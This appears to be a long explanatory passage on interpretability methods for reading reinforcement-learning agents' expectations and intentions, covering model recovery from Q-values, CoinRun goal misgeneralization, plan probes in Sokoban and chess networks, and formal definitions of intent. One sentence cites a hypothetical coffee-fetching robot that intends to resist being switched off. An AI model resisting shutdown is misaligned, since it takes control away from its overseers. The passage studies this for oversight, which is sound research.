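The recovered model is thousands of times more accurate than the values it came from, partly because many errors in the values cancel out. Suppose that in a maze with a discount factor of 0.9, all of the agent's values are half what they should be. A cell three steps from the goal then has a value of 0.365 instead of 0.729, and an action leading there has a Q-value of 0.328 instead of 0.656. Since 0.9 × 0.365 is also about 0.328, the action still matches the right cell. An error reduces the model's accuracy only if it makes a Q-value inconsistent with the value of the next state.

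Q-learning updates directly push an agent's values toward this consistency. So the values can contain accurate information about where the agent's actions lead, even when the agent is wrong about how much reward to expect.

The method also relies on assumptions that come from the researchers rather than the agent. For Reacher and MountainCar, Letcher and colleagues used a network that predicts the next state as the current state plus a small change, and they set that change close to zero at the start, so the network initially predicted that almost nothing moves. This is a sensible starting guess for physical systems over a short time, and it makes P-learning more likely to find a solution near the current state.

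This assumption also makes the error figures hard to interpret, because the paper doesn't explain how it normalises them. MountainCar's positions span 1.8 units, and the car moves at most 0.07 in one step. If normalising means dividing by the variance of the positions, a model in which the car never moves would have a position error of only about 0.006, slightly below the extracted model's overall error of 0.0067. The planning tests are better evidence, because nobody could plan a way up the hill with a model in which the car never moves.

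Even the planning tests depended partly on the form of the network. One of the new Reacher goals required velocities of 2, but the researchers had fitted the model only to states with velocities between −1 and 1. The agent's values cannot have determined the model's predictions outside that range, so the network must have extrapolated successfully.

But the results also depended on the agent. Letcher and colleagues trained Reacher agents with 42 different network sizes, ten times each, and extracted a model from every one. Agents that performed better gave more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between an agent's performance and its model's error. The extraction method was the same each time, so it alone can't explain why some models were more accurate than others.

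The two MountainCar agents are harder to interpret. Their models were much closer to each other than to the truth, so the models shared most of their errors. The agents may have learned the same mistakes despite having different goals, or using the same extraction method for both may have introduced the errors.

All these tests compare the extracted model with the true environment, so they cannot distinguish a method that finds the agent's beliefs from one that tends to find the truth. An agent with a known false belief would be a better test. Researchers could train an arm in a simulator where one joint is unusually heavy, then check whether the extracted model includes the extra weight. The equations do recover false beliefs in simple cases. For the pessimistic robot, they recovered its belief that it had a 25% chance of finding cans on low charge, when the true chance was 50%.

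Finding a unique table P does not show that the agent has a coherent belief. Letcher and colleagues prove that with as many goals as states, almost any set of Q-values, even random numbers, fits exactly one table. That table may contain impossible probabilities. If the drone's second Q-value were 0.6 instead of 0.5, the only solution would be (0.6, −0.2, 0.6). The drone's values for its two goals would then imply different expectations about the same flight.

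An observer who has Q-values for more goals than the recovery requires could look for such conflicts by recovering the model from some of the goals and using it to predict the Q-values for the rest. Accurate predictions would be good evidence that the agent's values share a single set of expectations. As with belief maps, though, the agent doesn't use the extracted model to act, so "belief" here can only mean the expectations implied by its values.

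### Recovering a model from behaviour alone

Many agents don't have Q-values for an observer to examine. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) prove in *General Agents Need World Models* that an agent's choices can be enough to recover its model of the environment if the agent is good at pursuing a wide range of multi-step goals. Letcher and colleagues discuss this result in an earlier draft of their paper and note that choices are not enough if every goal has only one step.

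For example, if the drone's goal is to reach the customer, it will fly whether it thinks the chance of success is 10% or 50%, because it cannot succeed by staying at its base. A goal that covers many flights can reveal more. Suppose the drone has to make 100 flights and can choose whether its goal is to reach the customer at most 30 times or more than 30 times. If it chooses more than 30, it probably expects to succeed on more than about 30% of flights. Repeating the choice with other numbers would show more precisely what success rate it expects.

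The proof requires the agent to be competent at roughly d × n² × m goals, where d is the number of steps in the longest goals, n is the number of states and m is the number of actions. Letcher and colleagues calculate that an environment with 100 states and 10 actions would require 10 million goals of up to 100 steps, compared with 100 goals for their own method. Even a perfect agent's choices leave some error in the recovered model. This error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√d, so halving it requires goals about four times as long.

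The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Q-values contain much more information than choices do. With 100 goals, the Q-tables for this environment would have 100 × 100 × 10 = 100,000 entries. An observer who can see those entries and knows the rewards needs far fewer goals, but Richens and colleagues' method also works on an agent whose internal values are hidden. Neither method has a proof for agents that see only part of the environment.

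### From the model to the expected future

A transition model describes what follows a single action. The observer combines it with the policy to get the visitation table, which gives the agent's expected future. A goal-conditioned agent has one transition model but usually a different policy, and so a different visitation table, for each goal. The observer can also calculate what the agent expects after actions it would never choose, such as the pessimistic robot's searches on low charge.

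A belief map recorded during training would have shown the same thing, but the two methods can disagree. A belief map keeps traces of earlier plans until the agent's values settle, while the recovered model contains only expectations that fit the current values. The recovered model's errors also build up with each step it predicts. If a model is wrong about 1% of steps, independently of one another, its chance of predicting a 20-step path correctly is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

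All of this requires the observer to know the rewards, and a small mistake about them distorts the model. Suppose the observer thinks the drone's first goal gives a reward of 9 for reaching the customer, when it really gives 10. From the Q-values of 5 and 0.5, the observer would then calculate probabilities of 50%, 10% and 40%, which wrongly include a chance of going to the depot.

If the rewards are completely unknown, more goals don't help, because each one adds its own unknown rewards. The drone's two Q-values would also fit an agent that expects to reach the customer half the time and the depot the other half, with no reward for the depot under either goal.

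An observer needs to know what each goal rewards before using an agent's values to recover its expectations. This is easier for agents that learn to reach particular places, because the reward usually follows from the definition of the goal. It is harder for an agent downloaded without its reward function. Even if its values cover hundreds of goals, the observer would first have to find out what each one rewards.

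## What trained networks reveal beyond the value they output

A Q-learning agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, so its value estimates determine its choices. Many modern agents instead have one output that chooses actions and another that estimates value. After training, the value output usually has no effect on what the agent does, so an observer can read it correctly and still misjudge the agent.

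### The actor and the critic

These agents are trained with actor-critic methods. The actor is the policy, and the critic typically estimates that policy's value function, V(s). The two can be separate networks or share all but the last few layers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the critic "a learned measuring instrument", which shows whether an action turned out better or worse than expected.

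A common form of that measurement is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Training makes the action more likely if δ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the can-collecting robot's critic has learned values of 8 for high charge and 4 for low charge. If the robot waits at high charge, δ is 1 + 0.5 × 8 − 8 = −3, so it will wait less often. If it searches instead, δ is 1 if the charge stays high and −1 if it drops, which averages to zero.

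Once training ends, the actor chooses actions by itself. A developer could delete the critic and the agent would behave exactly as before.

A critic of this kind also gives an observer fewer numbers than a Q-table, because it has one value per state instead of one for each action in each state. On the earlier five-by-five grid with known rewards, the critic and the policy together would give 25 equations for the transition model, compared with the Q-table's 100.

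During training, the critic's mistakes can spread to the actor. *Zero Collapse* (2026) examines an agent that learned to make bids. In one situation, bids just below a threshold were worth about 10 and bids just above it about 15, but the critic ranked them the other way round, so the actor received a signal that favoured the worse bids. In *Behavioral Cloning Outperforms Entropy-Regularized RL* (2026), an agent that had learned to treat a simulated tumour drifted into giving doses that controlled the disease without curing it. Along a course of treatment that did cure the tumour, the critic gave the agent's own dose a higher value than the curative dose in 96% of states. An observer could correctly infer from these values which dose the agent favoured, although the agent and the critic were both wrong about which dose was better.

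The critic may also have different information from the actor. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) trains one actor on two versions of cartpole with different gravity. A critic that doesn't receive the version as input learns a starting value between the two correct ones, so its estimate is wrong for both. Giving the critic this input can fix the problem, but the actor still doesn't receive it. The critic's values can then reflect facts that the agent cannot act on.

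### The CoinRun experiment

The original evidence that an actor and its critic can point to different goals comes from CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents to start at the left of each level and get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin ended the run and earned a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and went to the right-hand end.

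To find out what the critic had learned, the researchers compared its output on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The values were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They also mapped which parts of the image most affected the value, and found that the end wall affected it at least as much as the coin did.

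They then let the agent walk through the end wall. In a typical run, the critic's value peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall. If the actor had followed the critic's values, it would have stopped at the wall or returned to it, but it kept moving right and passed through the wall in all 114 cases in which it got that far.

| Part of the system | What it favoured | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
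| Designer's reward | Reaching the coin | The coin earned 10 and nothing else earned anything |
| Critic | Being beside the end wall | Values peaked there, with or without a coin |
| Actor | Moving right | It ignored misplaced coins and walked through the wall |

The designers had specified the reward correctly, but the coin, the wall and the far right always appeared together in training, so the rewards alone could not distinguish them. The critic was trained to predict reward, and the wall predicted it perfectly. The high value beside the wall is best understood as a forecast that a reward was about to arrive, which was false once the coin had moved. An observer relying on this forecast would have said that the agent was heading for the wall, and would have been right about its route until it walked through the wall.

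Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and critic have different inductive biases, meaning that they tend to learn different patterns from the same experience. The experiment shows that they learned different patterns, but not why. The training levels ended at the wall, so neither the actor nor the critic had any experience of the space beyond it. The researchers add that even a critic with correct values would not guarantee the right behaviour, because the actor could still differ from it.

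Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the actor part of the experiment in *CoinRun* but did not examine the critic. Their agent collected the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A simple program that only moved or jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%, and the researchers attribute the small difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards. In one level, their agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

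A larger set of disagreements comes from Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine whose network has one output that proposes moves and another that predicts who will win. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 puzzles for which the network's middle layers pointed to the winning move but its final output chose a different one. In 97.0% of them, the value output rated the winning chances higher after the correct move than after the network's own choice.

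The researchers selected puzzles that the move output got wrong, so the 97.0% is not a general rate of disagreement. They also had to feed both resulting positions into the network to get the values, whereas the move output uses only the current position. Still, an observer who relied on the values would have wrongly predicted the network's move in nearly all of these puzzles. The complete chess engine behaves differently because it searches through possible moves and uses the value output to evaluate the positions it reaches.

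### Why the impossibility result stops at the output

Yau and colleagues' theorem relies on two futures that have the same value. This limits what an observer can learn from the value alone, but a network calculates that value from thousands of activations, the outputs of its hidden layers. Many different patterns of activation can produce the same value, so two agents with identical value outputs may differ internally.

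In the theorem's two-branch example, a network that outputs a value of 2 could represent the upper branch, the lower branch, or neither in its hidden layers. It could learn that the starting state is worth 2 without storing any route to the reward. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a particular agent's activations contain its expected future.

### Reading a plan in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which an agent moves around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. It can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent trained on levels with four boxes and four targets. The agent had no built-in transition model or search procedure. Its network has three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. The network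 updates these numbers three times before each move, and Bush and colleagues call each update a "tick".

The researchers looked for two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each could be up, down, left, right or never. The correct answers depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers ran it for 3,000 episodes and labelled the squares afterwards.

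They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's activations. If g is the list of 32 numbers for a square, the probe calculates a score for each answer k:

score(k) = wₖ · g

The list wₖ contains the weights for answer k, and the probe picks the answer with the highest score. With five answers, the probe has only 5 × 32 = 160 weights, so it has little capacity to compute a plan itself.

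The researchers tested the probes on 1,000 new episodes and gave all five answers equal weight in the score, because a probe could otherwise do well by always choosing "never". The probes did far better than similar probes that read the board directly. Letting the probes read the surrounding squares as well improved their scores only a little, which suggests that the network stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

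Together, the probes' predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Plans grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, with several parts developing at once. In some illustrative examples, the agent first planned a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. To measure how plans improve, the researchers also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' predictions of its later behaviour became more accurate over those ticks.

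Unlike the finished behaviour, the probes can show a plan before the agent carries it out, or one that it later drops. But someone has to decide what to look for, and a probe trained on box movements can't reveal an expectation about anything else.

### Whether the agent uses what the probe finds

A probe can also find information that has almost no effect on the output. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) describes a language model whose activations contained an estimate of how unpredictable its next word would be. When the researchers pushed this estimate across its full range of 0.93 nats (a unit of unpredictability), the actual unpredictability changed by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 in other text.

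Bush and colleagues therefore tested whether the Sokoban agent uses its plans. They designed levels with a short route and a longer one, and the agent normally took the short one. They then added the probe's weights for a chosen answer to the activations at particular squares:

g ← g + wₖ

The researchers added the weights for "never" on the short route and the weights for the direction they wanted at the start of the longer route. The two routes were for the agent in half of the levels and for a box in the other half. The researchers counted the test as a success only if the agent solved the level by the longer route. For comparison, they repeated it with random weights of a similar size.

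| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe weights | Agent's route: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Changing the representation changed the behaviour in the way expected from the probe's labels. The comparison with random weights was necessary because they also succeeded about 30% of the time in most conditions, and some sets worked much more often than others. This may be because almost any disturbance on the short route can put the agent off it. The clearest evidence is from the third layer's box routes, where random weights almost never worked.

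The agent's plans developed during training alongside its ability to benefit from time to think. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent after every million steps for the first 50 million. The copies whose plans the probes could read best also solved the most additional levels when given time to think. The researchers also found signs of planning in an agent trained on a small version of Pac-Man and in a different kind of network, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

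### From probes to individual channels

Other researchers had found similar plans in a network with the same design. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues report a plan representation that predicts the network's actions about 50 steps ahead and influences those actions. They also noticed that the agent sometimes paces in circles at the start of a level, which gives the network more time to compute.

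Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then located the plan without probes. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square. The researchers inspected them all and found 59 that represent future paths, such as "a box will move down from here". Erasing the contents of these channels reduced the share of levels the agent solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, the researchers also erased a random 37 of the path channels, and the share still fell by 41.3%.

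They also compared changing the channels with changing activations through probes as ways to change the action the agent was about to take.

| What the researchers changed | Success using channels | Success using probes |
|---|---|---|
| Future box movements | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| Future agent movements | 53.2% | 20.7% |

Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes gave weight both to channels that carry the plan and to channels that only correlate with it. A probe can therefore predict behaviour well without identifying exactly what the agent uses. The scores for agent movements are low partly because the movement channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the researchers also included moments when it was pushing one.

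One of their examples closely resembles the ties in Yau and colleagues' theorem. A box can reach its target equally well by going down and then right or by going right and then down. At first, the channels show both routes. The "down" and "right" channels then suppress each other until only the slightly stronger one remains active, which settles the route. When the researchers cut the connections between the two sets of channels, both routes stayed active. An observer could identify the agent's chosen route from the channels, but not from a value output.

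Taufeeque and colleagues think the network probably calculates its value output by counting the active squares in the path channels. If they are right, the value output does not reflect where those squares are, so plans with the same number of squares would have the same value.

The channels also showed that the network ranks routes differently from its reward. The agent loses 0.1 reward for every step, so a longer route should score lower, but the path activations do not weaken as routes get longer. The agent still tends to choose short routes because the network extends each path by only a few squares per tick, and a short path usually connects a box to its target first. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. Under ordinary conditions, its behaviour would suggest that it was weighing the penalty for each step.

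### Look-ahead that does not decide the move

Earlier work on chess had shown that a network can represent future moves without searching through them explicitly. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied positions in which Leela's move output finds a single best line of play. A probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Replacing the activations at a square with those from a slightly altered position had an unusually large effect on the network's choice if a future move would land on that square. Parts of the network also carry information between the squares of earlier and later moves. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the evidence to seven moves ahead and found that the network considers several lines of play, although this behavior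 varies greatly with the position.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on the puzzles that the move output gets wrong, with similar results. A probe could still read the later moves of the winning line, and interfering with the network's representation of those moves still made the winning move less likely. The look-ahead was therefore working and affecting the output, but something else outweighed it.

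The researchers traced the problem to a preference for safe play in the last layers. In 87.3% of these puzzles, the solution involves giving up a piece, and in 68.3% the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one. When they adjusted the activations to counteract this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

An intervention can show that a represented future affects the agent's choice, but a further comparison is needed to show how much influence that future has relative to everything else in the network. In these positions, someone reading Leela's middle layers would often find a line ending in checkmate and then see Leela play a different move.

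### Value estimates inside language models

Researchers have recently also looked for value estimates in language models. A language model has no critic when it writes an answer, but its activations may still contain an estimate of how well things are going. It is hard to establish what such an estimate is about.

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, compared a model's activations before and after it met a hidden requirement in a guessing game. They used the average difference as a direction in the activations and called it the value axis. Pushing the activations towards high value made the model less likely to question its own work on mathematics problems, and pushing them the other way made it backtrack more.

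Jiang and colleagues then trained versions of the model to prefer a particular word from a list. When the model wrote the list's words in its own answer, the preferred word had the highest value 36.2% of the time, up from 21% before training. But raising a word's value where it appeared in the user's question did not make the model choose it more often. They take this as a sign that the axis reflects the model's confidence in what it is doing, not how desirable the word is. A high value would then indicate that the model expects to succeed, but it would not identify the goal.

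In *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a similar direction more directly. A language model moved through a maze described in text until an unavoidable wind carried it to a tile worth +15 or −15. Sometimes a message announced the destination three steps beforehand. The researchers subtracted the average activations after bad outcomes from those after good ones, and asked whether the resulting direction simply measures how good the outcome was.

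If it does, neither the wording of the result nor the earlier announcement should make a difference. Changing the wording had little effect. A direction based on results written as numbers kept at least 87% of its above-chance ability to separate good outcomes from bad when the results were written as sentences. The announcement mattered much more. A direction based on announced outcomes kept only 24% to 55% of that ability when there had been no announcement, even though the model had just read the same score in both cases. In the main model, replacing the remembered announcement with the opposite one slightly reversed the difference between good and bad outcomes.

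Li and colleagues also found that the direction could influence the main model's choices, but that the model mostly did not depend on it at the place they tested. Adding a typical amount of the direction changed 3.8% of the model's actions, compared with at most 1% for random directions. Removing it only reduced the difference between the model's responses to good and bad announcements from 0.313 to 0.303, on a scale where 0 means that both lead to the same actions.

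They repeated the tests after training the model on mazes with reinforcement learning. The direction now contributed much more to predicting future rewards. Removing it at three layers reduced the difference between the model's responses to good and bad announcements by 19%, compared with 2% before training. Its reading still depended on how the model had learned of the outcome. These changes come from a single training run, so another run might produce different ones.

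## Telling intended outcomes from merely expected ones

Suppose an observer has overcome all the difficulties described so far and has a complete, correct visitation table for an agent, along with the agent's rewards. The table covers everything the agent expects to happen, but it doesn't distinguish the ends the agent acts for from the means it uses to reach them, or from side effects that make no difference to it.

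### A bridge and a puddle

A delivery robot at its depot can set off or stay. If it stays, the run ends with no reward. If it sets off, it drives onto a bridge, and its wheels splash a puddle beside the ramp. One step later it reaches the customer and receives a reward of 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, setting off has a Q-value of 0.81 × 10 = 8.1.

In the state after the first step, the robot is on the bridge and the pavement is wet from the splash. The expected visits to states with each feature add up to 0.9. Neither feature brings a reward, so multiplying visits by rewards attributes all 8.1 to the delivery and nothing to the bridge or the splash. This calculation treats the two alike, even though the robot needs the bridge to make the delivery and could make it without the splash.

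The difference appears only when one event happens without the other. If someone lifted the robot onto the bridge, it would deliver the parcel without a splash. If a passing car splashed the puddle, a robot waiting at the depot would be no closer to the customer. On ordinary trips, reaching the bridge and splashing the puddle always occur together, so a table learned from those trips isn't based on any cases where only one occurred.

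Both events would count as intended outcomes in Yau and colleagues' looser sense of the phrase. Oddly, that sense would also make going bust an intended outcome of hitting for their badly trained blackjack agent, because its belief map gave a lot of weight to going bust after a hit.

### Guaranteeing the outcome

A stricter definition comes from Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Take an outcome of the agent's action, and imagine a guarantee that some other action would cause it too. If the guarantee would make the other action at least as good for the agent, then the agent intended the outcome. In symbols, an agent that takes action a intends outcome o if, for some alternative a′,

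U(a) ≤ U(a′ with o guaranteed)

where U is the total reward the agent expects. For the delivery robot, the alternative is to stay at the depot, which is normally worth 0.

| Event | Expected visits | Reward | Value of staying if the event were guaranteed | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel reaches the customer | 0.81 | 10 | 8.1 | End |
| Robot is on the bridge | 0.9 | 0 | 8.1 | Means |
| Puddle splashes | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | Side effect |

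If the robot could get onto the bridge by staying put, it would have no reason to set off, so it intends to cross the bridge. It would still have reason to set off if a splash were guaranteed even when it stayed put, so it merely expects the splash.

Guaranteeing both the delivery and the splash would also make staying worth 8.1. Ward and colleagues avoid counting the splash as intended by requiring the set of guaranteed outcomes to be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it would be enough. Guaranteeing the delivery is enough by itself, so the set excludes the splash.

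The definition also handles outcomes that are likely but unwanted. Ward and colleagues describe a robotic surgeon whose patient will certainly die without an operation and will probably die with one. Suppose the chance of surviving the operation is 10%, and the surgeon values survival at 1 and death at 0. Operating is then worth 0.1 and withholding surgery is worth 0. If withholding surgery were guaranteed to save the patient in the same 10% of cases, it would be worth as much as operating, so the surgeon intends survival. If it were instead guaranteed to cause death in the other 90%, it would still be worth 0, so the surgeon doesn't intend death, even though a visitation table would give death nine times the weight of survival.

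An observer can care as much about an agent's means as about its ends. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, a robot that fetches coffee has to acquire beans, operate an espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes. All three count as intended, but only the resistance would worry the robot's owner. Side effects can matter too, as with the drone's flight over a school playground. Ward and colleagues capture only what lawyers call direct intent, while indirect intent also covers the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends.

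### The agent's own model

This comparison uses the values the agent expects, so it depends on the agent's beliefs. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with a case that philosophers have discussed since the 1960s. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He becomes so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to run over the pedestrian, because he did not know who it was.

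The same applies to the puddle. Suppose a barrier blocks the far end of the bridge and opens on a timer. In every training run it happened to open just after the splash, and the robot's values imply that the splash opens it. Under that model, a robot that stayed at the depot would gain nothing from a guaranteed place on the bridge, because the barrier would be shut, and nothing from a guaranteed splash, because the robot would still be at the depot. The two guarantees together would be worth 8.1. The smallest sufficient set therefore contains both events, so this robot intends the splash as well as the crossing.

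On an ordinary day, this robot acts exactly like one that knows about the timer and has the same expected visits. An observer who applied the definition with the true transition model would wrongly call the splash a side effect. To apply the definition correctly, the observer needs the transition model implied by the agent's values, which Letcher and colleagues try to recover.

### Choosing the alternative and the variables

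Ward and colleagues built on a two-stage definition from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). First, an agent intends to affect a variable, such as whether a patient lives, if some other action would be at least as good were that variable fixed at the value the chosen action gives it. Second, the agent intends to bring about whichever value has the highest expected utility among those it thinks possible. A doctor who performs a dangerous lung operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, and intends survival because it is the better result.

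Both definitions compare the action with a chosen set of alternatives, and that choice affects which outcomes count as intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man with two job offers. Either job pays $1,000, which is worth 5 to him, and requires effort, which he values at −1. The first would also impress his girlfriend, worth 3, and the second would please his parents, worth 2. He takes the first, for a total of 7. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend, because not working would still be worth less than 7 if only one of those outcomes were guaranteed. Compared with the other job, he intends only to impress her, because he would earn the money either way.

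An equally good alternative removes the intention. If the delivery robot could reach the customer just as fast by a second bridge, it would not intend to cross the first one relative to that alternative, because the second route is already just as good without any guarantee. In Yau and colleagues' theorem, two branches likewise have the same value. The agent has no reason to prefer the branch it will take, though an observer may want to know which one that is.

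Whether an outcome counts as intended also depends on how the observer divides the world into variables. In one version of the trolley problem, someone pulls a lever to divert a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where hitting one man will stop it before it reaches five others. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that if the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death, the person intends the hit but not the death. If the model has a variable only for the death, the person intends the death.

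The can-collecting robot raised a similar question about whether it searches on low charge partly for the rescue that leaves it fully charged. Searching is worth 4 and waiting is worth 3. Suppose waiting also ran the battery flat in the half of cases where searching would. In those cases the robot would incur the penalty of 3 and gain the high charge, and waiting would average at most 2.5 overall, still less than searching. The robot therefore does not intend the flat battery. Now suppose the high charge is a separate variable, and waiting provides it without the penalty in the same half of cases. Waiting would then be worth 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 5 in those cases and 3 in the others, which averages 4. That equals the value of searching, so the robot does intend the high charge, along with the cans.

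Requiring the smallest sufficient set of outcomes can also exclude an end that the agent intends. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, a student studies to get good grades, which lead to a job. She values the grades and the job at 10 each and studying at -1. If the grades were guaranteed, the job would follow, so the grades alone form the smallest sufficient set, and the definition implies that she does not intend to get the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid this by adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment, which separates what she enjoys about the grades from the grades themselves. Ward and colleagues use a similar minimality condition, so their definition has the same problem and needs the same fix.

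Ward and colleagues mainly criticize the second stage, in which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner select the best possible value. Suppose a video recommendation algorithm earns the most when a user falls asleep with the app running, but can't influence whether this happens. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the algorithm intends that outcome. Ward and colleagues instead guarantee an outcome only in particular circumstances, and they prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if it believes its decision caused that outcome.

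### What the Q-values leave out

To apply either definition, an observer needs a transition model to predict what would follow if an event were guaranteed, the rewards to value the result, and the alternatives the agent might have chosen. Q-values rank these alternatives only as they are, without the event guaranteed.

In the delivery drone example, flying was worth 5 and staying 4. The rewards were 10 for the customer, 5 for the depot and 0 for a lost parcel, so any probabilities of the form (t, 1 − 2t, t) gave flying its value of 5. If the model treats each of these three results as a single chance outcome, Ward and colleagues' definition gives different intentions for different choices of t, even though the value estimates are the same.

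| Customer | Depot | Lost | What the drone intends by flying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | Leaving the parcel at the depot |
| 5% | 90% | 5% | Reaching the customer and leaving the parcel at the depot |
| 20% | 60% | 20% | Reaching the customer |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | Reaching the customer |

In the second row, guaranteeing the customer in the same 5% of cases would raise the value of staying to 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 4 = 4.3. Guaranteeing the depot in its 90% of cases would raise it to 4.9. The value exceeds 5 only if both are guaranteed. In the third row, guaranteeing the customer alone is enough, since 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2. The Q-values and rewards are the same in every row, so a precise definition of intention does not remove the ambiguity.

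Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition gives the same answers except in the second row, where the drone would intend only to reach the customer, even though it has only a 5% chance of doing so. They acknowledge that "hopes" is often a better word than "intends" when success depends on luck, as when someone buys a lottery ticket.

### Changing the reward or the route

Because psychologists cannot read a rat's transition model, they study why it presses a lever by changing something and seeing whether it still presses. Drummond and Niv (2024) describe two changes that should matter to an animal that acts for the sake of an outcome. The experimenter can make the outcome less desirable, which is called outcome devaluation, or break the link between the action and the outcome.

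The same two changes distinguish three kinds of agent. Suppose the delivery robot can now go north over the bridge to customer A, for a reward of 10, or south through a tunnel to customer B, for a reward of 5. Each trip takes two steps, so the routes are worth 8.1 and 4.05. In one test, the two customers swap rewards. In the other, the rewards stay the same but roadworks swap the destinations, so that the bridge leads to B and the tunnel to A. The robot learns about the change only by being placed on the bridge and in the tunnel. It then chooses a route from the depot, without having driven either full route since the change.

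| What the robot uses | Original values (north, south) | After the rewards swap | After the destinations swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored Q-values | 8.1, 4.05 | 8.1, 4.05 | 8.1, 4.05 |
| Visitation table and rewards | 8.1, 4.05 | 4.05, 8.1 | 8.1, 4.05 |
| Transition model and rewards | 8.1, 4.05 | 4.05, 8.1 | 4.05, 8.1 |

The robot should go south after either change. If it stores Q-values, it updates the entries for the bridge and the tunnel but not those for the depot, so it goes north both times. If it stores a visitation table, it can multiply the old visits by the new rewards, so it goes south as soon as the rewards swap. When the destinations swap, however, the depot's rows still contain 0.81 visits to A by the northern route, so it goes north. If it has a transition model, it can combine what it already knew about the road to the bridge with what it has learned about where the bridge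 leads, so it goes south both times. Such tests don't allow full trips from the depot, because a few of them would also correct the robot's choice when it uses Q-values or a visitation table.

A visitation table also gives wrong values after some reward changes. Suppose the tunnel has a side exit to customer C, who used to pay nothing and now pays 20. The robot never used that exit, so its table contains no visits to C and still gives the southern route a value of 4.05. A robot with a transition model would value the route at 0.81 × 20 = 16.2.

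### Rats and unwanted food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and also gave them a second type that did not depend on pressing. In one experiment the rats received the two foods on separate days, and in another the foods alternated strictly within each session. They then gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for and a control group an aversion to the other food.

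Next, both groups could press the lever, but no food arrived. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less. Withholding the food was essential, because a rat that pressed and received something disgusting could learn to stop. The control group had also acquired an aversion, which later tests confirmed was about as strong, so a general loss of appetite or the unpleasantness of the treatment would not explain the difference.

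The rats' pressing therefore depended on some stored link between the lever and the particular food, because a single stored value for pressing would not have changed until a rat pressed again and experienced the result. But devaluation changes only the reward, so a rat with something like a visitation table would pass this test as easily as one with a full model.

In later experiments, rats did not always pass. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) reviews results in which moderately trained rats pressed less after devaluation, while extensively trained rats kept pressing. The paper attributes the difference to two systems in the brain. One searches a tree of possible future events, as a planning program does. The other stores a single long-run value for each action, called a cached value, as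 a Q-table does. Devaluing the outcome does not change the cached value. Psychologists call behaviour goal-directed if it changes after devaluation and habitual if it does not.

Studies of brain damage in rats support the idea of two systems. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum still press less for devalued food, even after long training. But after damage to an area of the prefrontal cortex, even moderately trained rats keep pressing for food they no longer want.

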